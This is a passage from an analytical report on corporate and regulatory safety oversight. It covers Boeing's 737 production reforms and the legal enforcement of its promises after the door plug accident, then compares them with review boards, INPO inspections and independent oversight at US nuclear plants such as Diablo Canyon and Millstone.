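The FAA's production cap gave Boeing a strong financial reason to fix its factories, because Boeing had to satisfy the agency before it could increase production. Boeing's most important change was a "move ready" rule for the 737 line. An airplane may no longer move to the next position until workers have completed certain tasks, unless Boeing assesses the risk and makes a plan to deal with it. The airplane in the accident had moved through most of the factory with its rivets unrepaired.

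Boeing also added inspections at nine critical points in assembly and began to require its approval before Spirit could ship a fuselage. New members of the door team must now watch each task, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. More than 70,000 employees took part in production pauses to discuss quality.

With the FAA's help, Boeing chose six indicators for tracking the health of its production:

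- the share of employees who are proficient at their jobs
- hours of rework caused by defects from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
- shortages of parts
- total hours of rework per airplane
- unfinished jobs when an airplane leaves the factory
- defects that get past each inspection point

A bad reading on any of these is supposed to trigger a risk assessment. They are mostly leading indicators and would have detected some of the conditions behind the accident, such as inexperience and late work. None measures whether employees feel free to report problems.

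Boeing revised its removal instructions again in June 2024 and now allows only people with extra training to create a removal record. That should improve the records, but it does not stop someone from taking out bolts without creating one. A redesigned plug would give stronger protection. Two extra devices would hold it in place even without the bolts, and workers could not install the wall panel until they had engaged both. Removed bolts would hang from cords, so anyone could see they were out. In May 2025 Boeing expected to begin fitting the new design in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

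Boeing also decided to buy Spirit, which made about 70 percent of each 737 MAX. The two boards approved the deal in June 2024, and it closed in December 2025. Common ownership should make disputes like the weeks-long one over five rivets less likely. But Boeing's inspectors rejected the painted-over rivets when Spirit was an outside supplier, and they will now have to be just as strict with work done by colleagues.

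### Has Boeing changed?

Boeing can make a reasonable case that it has reformed. It replaced reminders with physical and procedural barriers, which are harder to ignore. In October 2025 the FAA ended its limit of 38 airplanes a month but kept its increased oversight. By June 2026 Boeing was building between 42 and 47 a month (Corry, 2026, *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*). In November it cleared a regulatory hurdle for a new 737 assembly line, though the FAA must still complete an audit before deliveries can start (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). In early December the smallest 737 MAX was days away from its first delivery after a lengthy certification (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*).

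Boeing has raised production more slowly than it might have hoped. Around June 2026 its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, was cautious about going beyond 47 aircraft a month, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*. In September production was taking longer than planned to stabilize at that rate because wing production had fallen behind, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The slow increase might reflect patience, but a wing shortage would have slowed production either way.

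Critics can point to how long Boeing had known about its problems. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported. Boeing had told the FAA in 2009 that it expected a formal safety management system to bring only small safety benefits. In 2015 it promised to adopt one as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses. Eight years later the system still did not fully cover the 737 line. Boeing is not legally required to have one until 2027.

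The critics gained more evidence in September 2026, when it emerged that Boeing had paid the FAA a $3.1 million fine that January. The FAA had cited hundreds of quality violations at Renton and Wichita. It also said that a Boeing employee had pressured an authorized representative to approve an airplane that did not meet the applicable standards (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). Boeing had reorganized its unit members to prevent this kind of interference. But the fine also covered the door plug accident, so at least some of the conduct it penalized came before the latest reforms. The FAA said the fine was the largest it could legally impose, but it was a far weaker deterrent than the production cap.

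The main gap in the evidence is what employees think now. The surveys the FAA panel used date from before the accident, so they cannot show whether mechanics now trust Speak Up more or whether unit members feel safer refusing an approval. The rise in Speak Up reports since 2023 is not clear evidence of greater trust, because publicity after the accident could explain part of it. In June 2025 the NTSB asked the FAA to convene another independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture, partly because it thought the safety management system could not succeed without accurate, continuing data of this kind.

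The available evidence suggests that Boeing has improved its factory controls, but under close supervision and mostly while building fewer airplanes than it wanted to. Ortberg is now aiming for 52 737 MAXs a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Boeing was building 737s at about that rate before the first MAX crash. The FAA panel warned that Boeing was losing experienced unit members and would need to train more to sustain or increase production. If Boeing meets its target, it will reach that rate before the FAA is due to finish its promised improvements in oversight.

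## How prosecutors and courts enforced Boeing's promises

After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing promised reforms both to prosecutors and in a court settlement. A company can quietly abandon a reform it adopted voluntarily, but breaking promises like these can lead to a criminal charge or another lawsuit. This threat works only if someone outside the company can tell whether it is keeping its promises and is willing to act when it isn't.

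### The 2021 agreement

On January 7, 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to suspend the case for three years, an arrangement called a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need for a new airplane. The two had concealed that the flight-control software later involved in both crashes could operate at low speeds. Boeing wanted the FAA to require only computer-based training, which cost airlines much less than simulator sessions.

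The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) put the total cost to Boeing at $2.51 billion, most of it compensation. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion, minus whatever Boeing had already paid them for the grounding of their planes, and the victims' families were to receive $500 million. The criminal penalty of $243.6 million equaled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training and was at the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range.

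Boeing also had to run a compliance program to prevent and detect fraud, especially in its dealings with regulators and airlines. Boeing itself tested the program and reported to prosecutors at least every three months. Prosecutors decided against an independent monitor, partly because they thought the misconduct involved few people and no senior managers. They also gave Boeing credit for its new board safety committee and for having its engineers report to the chief engineer.

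John Coffee, a Columbia University law professor, told Corporate Crime Reporter that he had never seen such a finding in a deferred prosecution agreement. He said that an outside law firm usually investigates the company and stakes its reputation on the result, but that this had not happened at Boeing. Prosecutors therefore had a weak basis for concluding that the problem was small enough for Boeing to supervise its own reform.

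### The finding that Boeing broke the agreement

The door plug blew out two days before the three years ended. Prosecutors had another six months to decide whether Boeing had complied, and on May 14, 2024, they told the court that it had not. Such findings are rare, according to NYU's *Keeping Deferred Corporate Charges Deferred*.

Prosecutors gave their reasons in an attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Before delivering a 737 MAX to a US customer, Boeing certifies to the FAA that the plane is airworthy, and the employee who signs relies on factory records. If those records are false, the certification may be false too. Prosecutors concluded that Boeing had not done enough to extend its anti-fraud program to the factories where workers create the records.

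The prosecutors gave three main examples. First, in risk assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing had found that work done out of sequence could lead it to deliver an unairworthy plane, but senior executives prioritized keeping planes moving through the factory. Second, employees had repeatedly failed to record the removal of parts. Third, Boeing had received hundreds of reports of improper stamping and responded with training, but had not adequately tested whether the training worked. In April 2024 it disclosed false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina, where the employees involved had not understood the rules. Boeing did not endorse these conclusions, and the attachment describes them as the prosecutors' own views.

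The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) called the finding "extraordinarily aggressive" and suggested that the door plug accident had motivated it as much as any serious breach. The timing supports this suspicion, because the FAA had been taking action over Boeing's removal records since 2019, but prosecutors did not declare a breach until after the accident. Mechanics filling in forms incorrectly is also considerably different from two pilots misleading a regulator.

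But the timing also counts against letting Boeing report on itself. Before the finding, an opponent of a monitor quoted by JD Supra had said that "the system is working" and that more oversight would duplicate the Justice Department's. Prosecutors later concluded that the system had been failing during the same period. An accident led them to say so publicly within about four months, after three years of regular reports had not.

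### From an independent monitor to a consultant

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve probation and accept an independent monitor. Manufacturing Dive reported that Boeing could not have used attorney-client privilege to withhold information from the monitor. Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas handling the case, rejected the deal that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. O'Connor also objected to diversity considerations in the selection, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

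The government then offered Boeing easier terms. Under the non-prosecution agreement of May 29, 2025, prosecutors would drop the charge and Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Suspended for three years | Guilty plea | Dropped, but prosecutors can refile it |
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million |
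| Required spending on compliance and safety | No set amount | $455 million over three years | $455 million, counted from July 2024 |
| Outside check | None | Independent monitor | Compliance consultant |

The second fine brought the total to $487.2 million, the legal maximum. Boeing also agreed to pay the families another $444.5 million, or about $1.3 million for each person killed. At least 80 percent of its directors had to attend a meeting in person with any families who wished to come.

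Boeing proposes the consultant, and prosecutors approve or reject its choice. Candidates need experience in fraud law and corporate compliance, but not in aviation. The consultant may examine whether Boeing's compliance program is properly connected to its safety and quality programs, but may not review the substance of its design, engineering or manufacturing decisions. By contrast, BP's process safety monitor after Deepwater Horizon examined the drilling itself. Boeing can reject any of the consultant's recommendations if it gives prosecutors its reasons, and it can withhold legally privileged material. The consultant's reports are confidential by default.

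The consultant has some independence. If a senior manager may have broken the law, the consultant is supposed to go straight to prosecutors, and neither the consultant nor Boeing may discuss a future job during the agreement. A second technical opinion on manufacturing would also have been useful. The case for leaving manufacturing to the FAA is that it has the engineers to judge it and had increased its oversight, but the agency had been taking action over removal records for years without making sure that Boeing's remedies worked.

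The obligations in the 2025 agreement last for two years from the signing or from the date Boeing retained the consultant, whichever was later. Unless prosecutors release Boeing early, the obligations will end in May 2027 at the earliest. Prosecutors can add up to a year if Boeing breaks the terms. Soon after the agreement ends, Boeing's chief executive must certify that the company met its compliance obligations, and a knowingly false statement could be a crime.

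### How the criminal case ended

O'Connor approved the dismissal on November 6, 2025, although he thought it was a mistake. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (N.D. Tex. 2025), he wrote that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep airline passengers safe. In 2024 prosecutors had insisted that Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor. Now they trusted it to choose a consultant because, they said, it had made "meaningful progress" on compliance.

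Prosecutors also said they might lose at trial, since a jury had acquitted one of Boeing's technical pilots. O'Connor called this concern "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession. But the law required him to let prosecutors drop the case unless they had acted in bad faith, even if he disagreed with them about the public interest.

Some of the families appealed. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the law on victims' rights did not let it review the merits of the dismissal. It also confirmed that prosecutors could refile the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement. In May, the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

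In *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close* (2025), the defense lawyer Jonathan Sack saw the case as showing how much discretion prosecutors have and how little judges can do about it. In both agreements, prosecutors alone decide whether Boeing has kept its promises. They can easily act against a breach, but nobody can compel them to. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the priorities of whoever runs the Justice Department.

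### The shareholder settlement

Boeing's shareholders had meanwhile sued its directors over the two crashes in a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The two sides settled in November 2021, and the Delaware court approved the deal in March 2022. Boeing received $237.5 million and accepted several terms about how its board would work, which Zurn summarizes.

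Most of the terms made binding the changes Boeing had already made by 2020: the Aerospace Safety Committee, the safety organization's reporting line to it, regular safety reports to directors, and separate people as chief executive and chair. Another term required at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aerospace, engineering or product safety oversight. That requirement is fairly loose, because someone with an engineering background who had never worked on aircraft could qualify. Zurn's summary gives no end date for any of these terms, whereas both agreements with prosecutors had fixed durations.

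### Why the suit over the door plug failed

After the door plug accident, three public pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026.

Under a doctrine named after the 1996 case *Caremark*, directors of Delaware companies are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. Shareholders must show that the directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system, or that they knowingly ignored a clear warning of lawbreaking or serious harm to the company. The warning must be closely related to the harm that followed.

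The first suit had survived because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports before the crashes, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). The board had both by 2024, so the pension funds instead argued that the reports were warnings, and described them over 95 pages of their complaint. Zurn agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn thought regular reports showed that the directors were paying attention, and that the pension funds' argument would turn good practice into evidence of disloyalty.

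Zurn also found that the reports contained no warning of this particular accident. Many described general business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce or defective parts from suppliers. Others concerned problems that the funds had not connected to the missing bolts, including poor control of tools and retaliation against the employees who approve aircraft for the FAA.

The funds also claimed that the board had put profit first by approving production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn compared this with an earlier case about the coal company Massey Energy, whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs. Nobody had alleged that Boeing's targets were illegal, and managers had postponed production increases when problems arose.

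Zurn decided whether the directors had tried in good faith to oversee safety, not whether their efforts had made Boeing's airplanes safer. A board can pass this test even if its remedies fail, as Boeing's efforts to reduce improper stamping did. Zurn also ruled before any trial, based on the complaint and company documents. The ruling is therefore good evidence that safety information reached the directors, but weak evidence of whether they used it well.

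### Should a second failure bring stricter liability?

Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance for the court to expand directors' liability. The "repeat offender" argument is that a company should face harsher consequences if it commits misconduct, promises reform and then fails again. Boeing's directors had more reason than most to be skeptical when managers told them a problem was under control.

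Debevoise reads the ruling as rejecting this argument, because repeated safety concerns do not lower the standard for proving bad faith. The firm also notes that the crashes arose from software and design, while the door plug accident arose from manufacturing. This difference matters to whether the crashes gave directors warning of missing bolts, but it matters less to whether the board had learned to check what managers told it, since the new safety committee was responsible for manufacturing too.

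A stricter rule for directors could still do harm, because if every report of a problem after a first accident increased their personal risk, they would have a reason to ask for fewer reports. It makes more sense to impose the harsher penalty on the company, and prosecutors partly did so. In 2021 they set Boeing's fine at the bottom of the suggested range, and after the breach they raised the total to the top of that range.

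Another Delaware judge has been more willing to let such suits proceed. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden contrast Zurn's ruling with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank. The judge in that case held that several warnings could together amount to a red flag, even if none would have been enough alone. The bank's directors had also allegedly taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they planned how to replace the revenue. The pension funds had no comparable evidence that Boeing's board had knowingly allowed violations to continue for profit.

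Much of the published commentary on the ruling comes from law firms that advise companies. Wachtell Lipton (2026) called it "a welcome reminder" that a documented, good-faith effort protects directors. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, praise clear committee responsibilities and written records of how a board follows up on problems. They disclose that their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented Boeing and the directors in the case. This advice is about defending directors against lawsuits, and a board could follow all of it without learning whether mechanics were recording the bolts they removed.

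## Permanent review boards at US nuclear utilities

The NRC expects US nuclear utilities to have each plant's safety decisions reviewed by people who do not run the plant, for as long as it operates and whether or not anything has gone wrong. BP and Boeing, by contrast, created most of their new oversight bodies after their own accidents, and some of those bodies had an end date.

### Where the requirement comes from

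The central rule, Appendix B to the NRC's reactor licensing regulations, dates from 1970 and covers quality assurance, the planned checks that give a utility confidence that equipment will work when needed. Quality assurance staff must have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", and auditors may not be directly responsible for the work they audit. A utility must explain in its license application how it will meet these criteria, according to NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*.

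The provision for a review board comes from an industry standard, ANSI N18.7-1976, which calls for independent review of plant operations. Appendix B does not mention such a board. The NRC endorsed the standard in its guidance, which is binding only on utilities that promise to follow it.

Many plants originally made these commitments in their technical specifications, the operating rules attached to a license. In the 1990s the NRC let utilities move them into their quality assurance programs, which are easier to change. A utility needs the NRC's approval before it reduces a commitment in its program. It can make other changes itself and report them periodically, as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, explained in a letter to the NRC.

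After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC found that several systems important to safety were missing from the plant's quality assurance list. As a result, the utility had not designed, built or maintained them to a high enough standard, according to the NRC's *Expand QA List*, and other plants had the same problem.

The agency also required new plants to have an independent safety engineering group of at least five full-time engineers. The engineers were to work at the plant, report to an executive outside power production, and study problems at other plants as well as their own. Such a group might have noticed the 1977 valve failure at Davis-Besse.

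### The plant's own committee

The first layer of review is a committee of the plant's own managers, often called the Plant Operations Review Committee. Its members typically run departments such as operations, maintenance, engineering and radiation protection. They review proposed changes to equipment and procedures and advise the plant manager.

The committee knows the plant well but is not independent of it. The NRC's older model license terms partly addressed this by requiring the committee to notify a senior executive and the independent review board in writing within 24 hours if the plant manager disagreed with it. The manager's decision still stood in the meantime.

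Committees like this can also have too much to read. TVA once limited its committees' review of administrative procedures to those that needed a formal safety evaluation, to reduce what it called the "administrative burden". That may have left more time for important matters, but it meant somebody else had to decide correctly which procedures were important.

### The nuclear safety review board

A nuclear safety review board is a standing committee, usually with outside experts, that reviews a plant's safety for the utility's senior executives. Each utility writes its own board's charter, but many have used the minimum terms in ANSI N18.7-1976 and the NRC's model license terms.

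| Subject | Typical minimum terms |
|---|---|
| Membership | At least five people, with only a minority from the plant's operating staff |
| Expertise | Between them, members must understand fields such as plant operations, nuclear engineering, chemistry, metallurgy, instruments and radiation safety |
| Quorum | A majority of members, including the chair or a deputy; only a minority of those present may be responsible for running the plant |
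| Meetings | Two a year, or one a quarter when a plant is new |
| Required reviews | Safety evaluations of plant changes, proposed license changes, violations of NRC rules and significant operating problems |
| Reporting | To the senior executive responsible for nuclear power |
| Power | To advise |

These terms allow a utility to fill the board entirely with its own employees, but utilities commonly add outsiders, such as retired nuclear executives or former regulators. The board at the Palisades plant in Michigan includes senior technical experts and executives from inside and outside the company, according to the plant's owner, Holtec International.

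The board cannot shut down a reactor or block a modification. TVA's *Nuclear Quality Assurance Plan* describes its board's reviews as "additional assurance", and the utility's executives remain responsible for acting on them. After Deepwater Horizon, BP's central safety department had more formal power because it could stop a rig from starting work. However, others can shut down a nuclear plant, including the licensed operators in its control room and the NRC.

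A review board's influence depends on its members' reputations and on an executive who wants to hear from them. Outside members can compare the plant with others they have known, and they don't need a promotion from its manager. But the utility chooses and pays them, and most have spent their careers in the same industry, so they may share its blind spots. A board that meets a few times a year also depends heavily on the plant's staff to choose what it sees. Millstone and Davis-Besse both had review boards while serious safety problems developed there.

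### Internal oversight staff

The utility's own quality assurance or nuclear oversight department works all year, auditing the plant, watching maintenance and following up on earlier problems. The industry standard allows at most two years for a full cycle of audits covering every safety-related function, according to a submission to the NRC by the Nuclear Management Company (NMC), which ran plants for several utilities.

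Inspectors can also stop a particular job. TVA's plan defines a "hold point" as a step at which work must stop until someone has inspected or examined it. But a hold point works only if the job is on record, and at Boeing nobody had recorded the opening of the door plug.

The quality assurance program of Constellation Energy Nuclear Group had an appendix on the roles of the plant committee, the review board and the safety engineering group. But utilities have not always kept every layer of review. TVA asked to eliminate what it called its independent technical review function, and the NRC approved, according to the NRC notice *Forwards rev 9 to TVA-NQA-PLN89-A*. Such a change may be reasonable, for instance if two groups are doing the same work, but a series of them can leave a plant with fewer independent reviewers than the NRC wanted after Three Mile Island.

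### The directors' nuclear committee

The NRC does not require a utility's board of directors to have a nuclear committee, but several large operators, including Constellation, Duke Energy and Entergy, have had one. These committees usually monitor the plants' safety and operating performance, major spending and relations with the NRC. Their members are directors, so they can question the chief executive and influence budgets, which a nuclear safety review board cannot do directly.

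A nuclear committee also has better sources available than Boeing's safety committee, which relied mainly on management's reports before the door plug accident. A utility's directors can ask to meet the review board's chair, read the NRC's published inspection reports and hear the results of the industry's own evaluations. They need to get this information directly, because if the chief nuclear officer condenses it into a few slides, they are relying on the person they are supposed to oversee.

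### How a plant modification passes through the layers

Suppose engineers want to replace the controls on a backup cooling valve with a digital system.

1. The engineers first decide whether they need the NRC's permission. An NRC rule known as 50.59 sets out eight tests. They include whether the new controls would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, and whether they could create a new type of accident. Failing any one of the tests means that the utility must apply for a license amendment.
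2. The plant committee reviews the design and the engineers' answers. The operations manager might ask, for example, whether one software fault could disable two valves at once. The committee then advises the plant manager to approve or reject the change.
3. If the change passes all eight tests, the plant can install the controls without asking the NRC. Quality assurance inspectors check the work at the hold points.
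4. The nuclear safety review board examines the written evaluation at a later meeting, perhaps months after the installation. It checks whether the engineers were right that they did not need permission. If they had decided that they did, the board would have reviewed the proposal before the utility sent it to the NRC.
5. The directors' committee will probably never hear about the valve unless the project is very expensive, delays the plant's restart or goes wrong.

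Changes therefore reach the least independent people first and the most independent last, if at all. This is sensible when there are many routine changes, since a board that meets twice a year could not approve each one in advance. But if the engineers wrongly classify a risky change as minor, the plant may run with it for months before an outsider reads their reasoning.

### The industry's own inspectors

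A utility's review board sees mainly that utility's plants, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) compares plants across companies. The industry founded INPO in December 1979, after utilities realized that an accident at any one of them could threaten all the others. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

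About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes employees of other utilities, who watch operators, maintenance crews and managers at work. Because these employees do similar jobs, they can recognize poor practice even when it breaks no rule. INPO presents the findings to the utility's chief executive and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual meeting, it also shows chief executives how their plants compare, so a poor rating is embarrassing.

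INPO's ratings also affect the premiums that utilities pay to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer they own. NEIL covers essentially all nuclear utility property in the United States, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). Its members share one another's losses, so each utility has a financial reason to want the others inspected strictly.

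INPO has helped to remove executives, though it cannot revoke a license or fine anyone. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, blaming its senior management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. The shutdown had made INPO's criticism harder for the company to ignore.

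After Deepwater Horizon, some people proposed INPO as a model for the oil industry. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success more to the involvement of chief executives and to tough but private reviews than to federal authority or penalties. It reported that US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent in the three years before the article. This increase is weak evidence of INPO's effect on safety. Well-maintained plants break down less, but utilities also learned to refuel faster and had growing commercial reasons to keep their reactors running.

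INPO's independence is also limited. According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, so executives oversee the organization that evaluates their plants. This gives them a reason to take INPO's findings seriously, but it could also make INPO reluctant to criticize the whole industry.

INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. Its supporters argue that employees speak more openly and evaluators write more bluntly when the report will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A public interest group sued to see reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. Because of this secrecy, people living near a plant cannot find out its rating or check whether INPO missed something.

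The NRC can read INPO's evaluations. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using them in place of its own inspections, although it had sometimes decided against issuing a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. NRC inspections would add little to INPO's conclusions if they relied on them.

### A public committee at Diablo Canyon

California has an unusual alternative at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant owned by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a panel of three experts, grew out of a 1988 settlement over how much PG&E's customers would pay for the plant. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state's energy commission each appoint one member from candidates nominated by the president of the state's utility regulator, according to Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 712.1*.

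Members serve staggered three-year terms, according to a resolution on appointments by the regulator, the CPUC. They examine the plant every year and can make additional site visits. The committee must continue at least until the plant has closed and all its used fuel is in dry storage, so PG&E cannot dissolve it when attention fades. BP's monitors, by contrast, were appointed for only four or five years.

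The committee (DCISC) meets in public and publishes its reports. Since September 2022, state law has also required it to send its annual report to the NRC, the governor, the legislature, two state commissions and PG&E, according to a DCISC letter. In June 2026, NRC staff were due to present their annual assessment of the plant at a committee meeting and to answer questions from the public outside the meeting (NRC, 2026).

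Opponents of the plant can therefore put technical arguments to experts who do not work for PG&E. At one meeting, a speaker used PG&E's documents to argue that tests from 2003 had indicated probable embrittlement, a loss of toughness in metal, by 2021. The committee heard from both the speaker and PG&E's managers, the Santa Barbara Independent reported. An ordinary review board could discuss the same tests, but the public would not know what the board asked or how the managers answered.

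The committee can recommend changes but cannot give orders to PG&E's staff or shut down a reactor. The three members at that meeting had worked together for more than 15 years, so public appointment does not guarantee a fresh perspective. Long service helps members notice slow changes at a plant, but they may also become used to its weaknesses. Employees may be less frank with the committee because it reports publicly, so it works best alongside INPO's confidential evaluations, which Diablo Canyon also receives.

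### What the 2025 and 2026 changes mean

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to thoroughly revise its regulations and license reactors faster. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed a rule of more than 550 pages that it said could save itself and the industry $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Public comments closed on August 31. The rule was still a proposal on October 22, when the NRC announced a separate rule on test data. The agency described that rule as its first major reactor rule change under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026).

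The proposal would keep Appendix B but add a voluntary alternative, Appendix T. Appendix T would still require qualified people with enough authority and independence from their managers to assess every part of a quality assurance program, according to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. A company could use it only for a plant that repeats an earlier design with no change to the safety equipment, so existing utilities would not automatically lose their review boards. But the NRC might no longer oversee some suppliers to plants using Appendix T, leaving more of that checking to the companies.

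The proposed changes to rule 50.59 could affect existing plants more. Engineers could use a numerical risk estimate to show that a modification causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or malfunction. Under the limits described in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), each change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year (one in 2 million) to the estimated frequency of core damage, and the plant's total would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ a year (one in 10,000). Separate limits would apply to large releases of radiation.

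If a plant's estimated core damage frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year and the digital valve controls add 3 × 10⁻⁷, the change would pass. By this measure alone, the plant could make more than 260 changes of that size before its total reached 10⁻⁴. In practice, many modifications reduce risk, and the proposal would also require adequate safety margins and backup protections. Still, a review board would need members who could challenge the risk model, because a small error in it could exceed the limit for a single change.

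The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a permanent expert group that advises the NRC, broadly supported the proposal. It thought Appendix T would be an adequate substitute for Appendix B at the plants allowed to use it, and suggested considering it for new designs too. But it warned that removing detailed requirements could accidentally create new safety weaknesses, and that such a broad, quickly written rule might contain contradictions.

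The NRC is also reducing some outside checks. In March 2026 it approved a leaner program of routine inspections that focuses more on the largest risks, Nuclear News reported. In November it announced a rule focusing the advisory committee's reviews on new designs and other important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would use the committee's expertise "where it matters most". That may be a better use of experts' time, but utilities' own reviewers will then have to catch more of the problems that look routine at first.

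## When nuclear review boards missed the danger: Millstone and Davis-Besse

The layers of review at Millstone, in Connecticut, and Davis-Besse, in Ohio, failed for different reasons. Managers at Millstone punished employees who raised concerns, while managers at Davis-Besse treated the warning signs as minor even though employees reported them many times.

### Millstone: a plant where speaking up was risky

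By mid-1996 all three Millstone reactors were shut down, and the NRC had put the plant on its "watch list" of facilities with significant weaknesses. Since 1991, the owner, Northeast Utilities, had been studying how it treated employees who raised safety concerns. Its January 1996 review reached much the same conclusions as the earlier ones: managers resolved problems poorly, lacked accountability, and tended to punish those employees. It also found that managers were generally unable to admit mistakes. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) summarizes these findings.

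The NRC also reviewed ten years of its own dealings with Millstone. Employees had brought the agency an average of 42 allegations a year, which suggested they did not trust the company's channels. The agency had confirmed many of the allegations and cited the company for violations, but the company's handling of employees' concerns had not improved.

The NRC imposed a $2.1 million fine, a record at the time, but the shutdown cost far more. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a frequent critic of the NRC, repair bills and lost revenue from the idle reactors nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities. In May 1996, when the reactors were already shut down, the nuclear committee of the company's board set up a team to evaluate the nuclear program.

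The NRC found that Northeast Utilities' oversight programs, including quality assurance, had not worked, and in August 1996 it ordered an independent check of the company's technical repairs. A second order in October required the company, before restarting any reactor, to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an outside organization to oversee the plan. The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants for the job.

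Little Harbor had several protections that BP's refinery monitor lacked a decade later. Its staff could go anywhere on the site, and none of them were allowed to have worked on the activities they oversaw. It reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every three months, so managers could not soften its findings before the NRC saw them. The company had to respond to every recommendation. Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for the company for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would not be tempted to write favorable reports to win more business.

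### Measuring whether employees felt safe

Little Harbor and the NRC combined several kinds of evidence to judge whether employees were afraid to speak, since no single number could measure this. They surveyed employees, checked how well and how quickly the company investigated concerns, and examined complaints of harassment. The NRC also tracked how many allegations employees brought to it directly. NRC staff counted about a dozen meetings with Little Harbor and the company between May 1997 and January 1999, all near the plant and open to the public.

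Retaliation remained a problem after the outsiders arrived. In the summer of 1997, a case arose involving employees who worked on motor-operated valves. The company and Little Harbor both investigated, and NRC staff judged the response prompt and thorough. Under the earlier system, the employees might have had to take the case to the NRC themselves.

The NRC authorized Millstone's Unit 3 to restart in June 1998 but required Little Harbor to continue its oversight. Unit 2 restarted in May 1999, and Unit 1 never ran again. In January 1999 the head of the NRC's staff recommended ending Little Harbor's oversight. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) explained that survey results had held up and that allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over four or five months. Little Harbor had also been little involved for seven months.

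That was a short trial after at least five years of failed reforms. In August 1998 NRC evaluators had listed eight matters to keep watching, including who would monitor the working climate once Little Harbor left. They found adequate progress two months later, but the NRC had still not closed its enforcement case over the valve program when Travers made the recommendation. The commissioners lifted the order in early 1999. NRC staff later reported that Little Harbor's audits had continued, which required waiving the 12-month ban on further work. Some local residents wanted Little Harbor to stay, but the waiver removed a safeguard against it reporting favorably to win more work.

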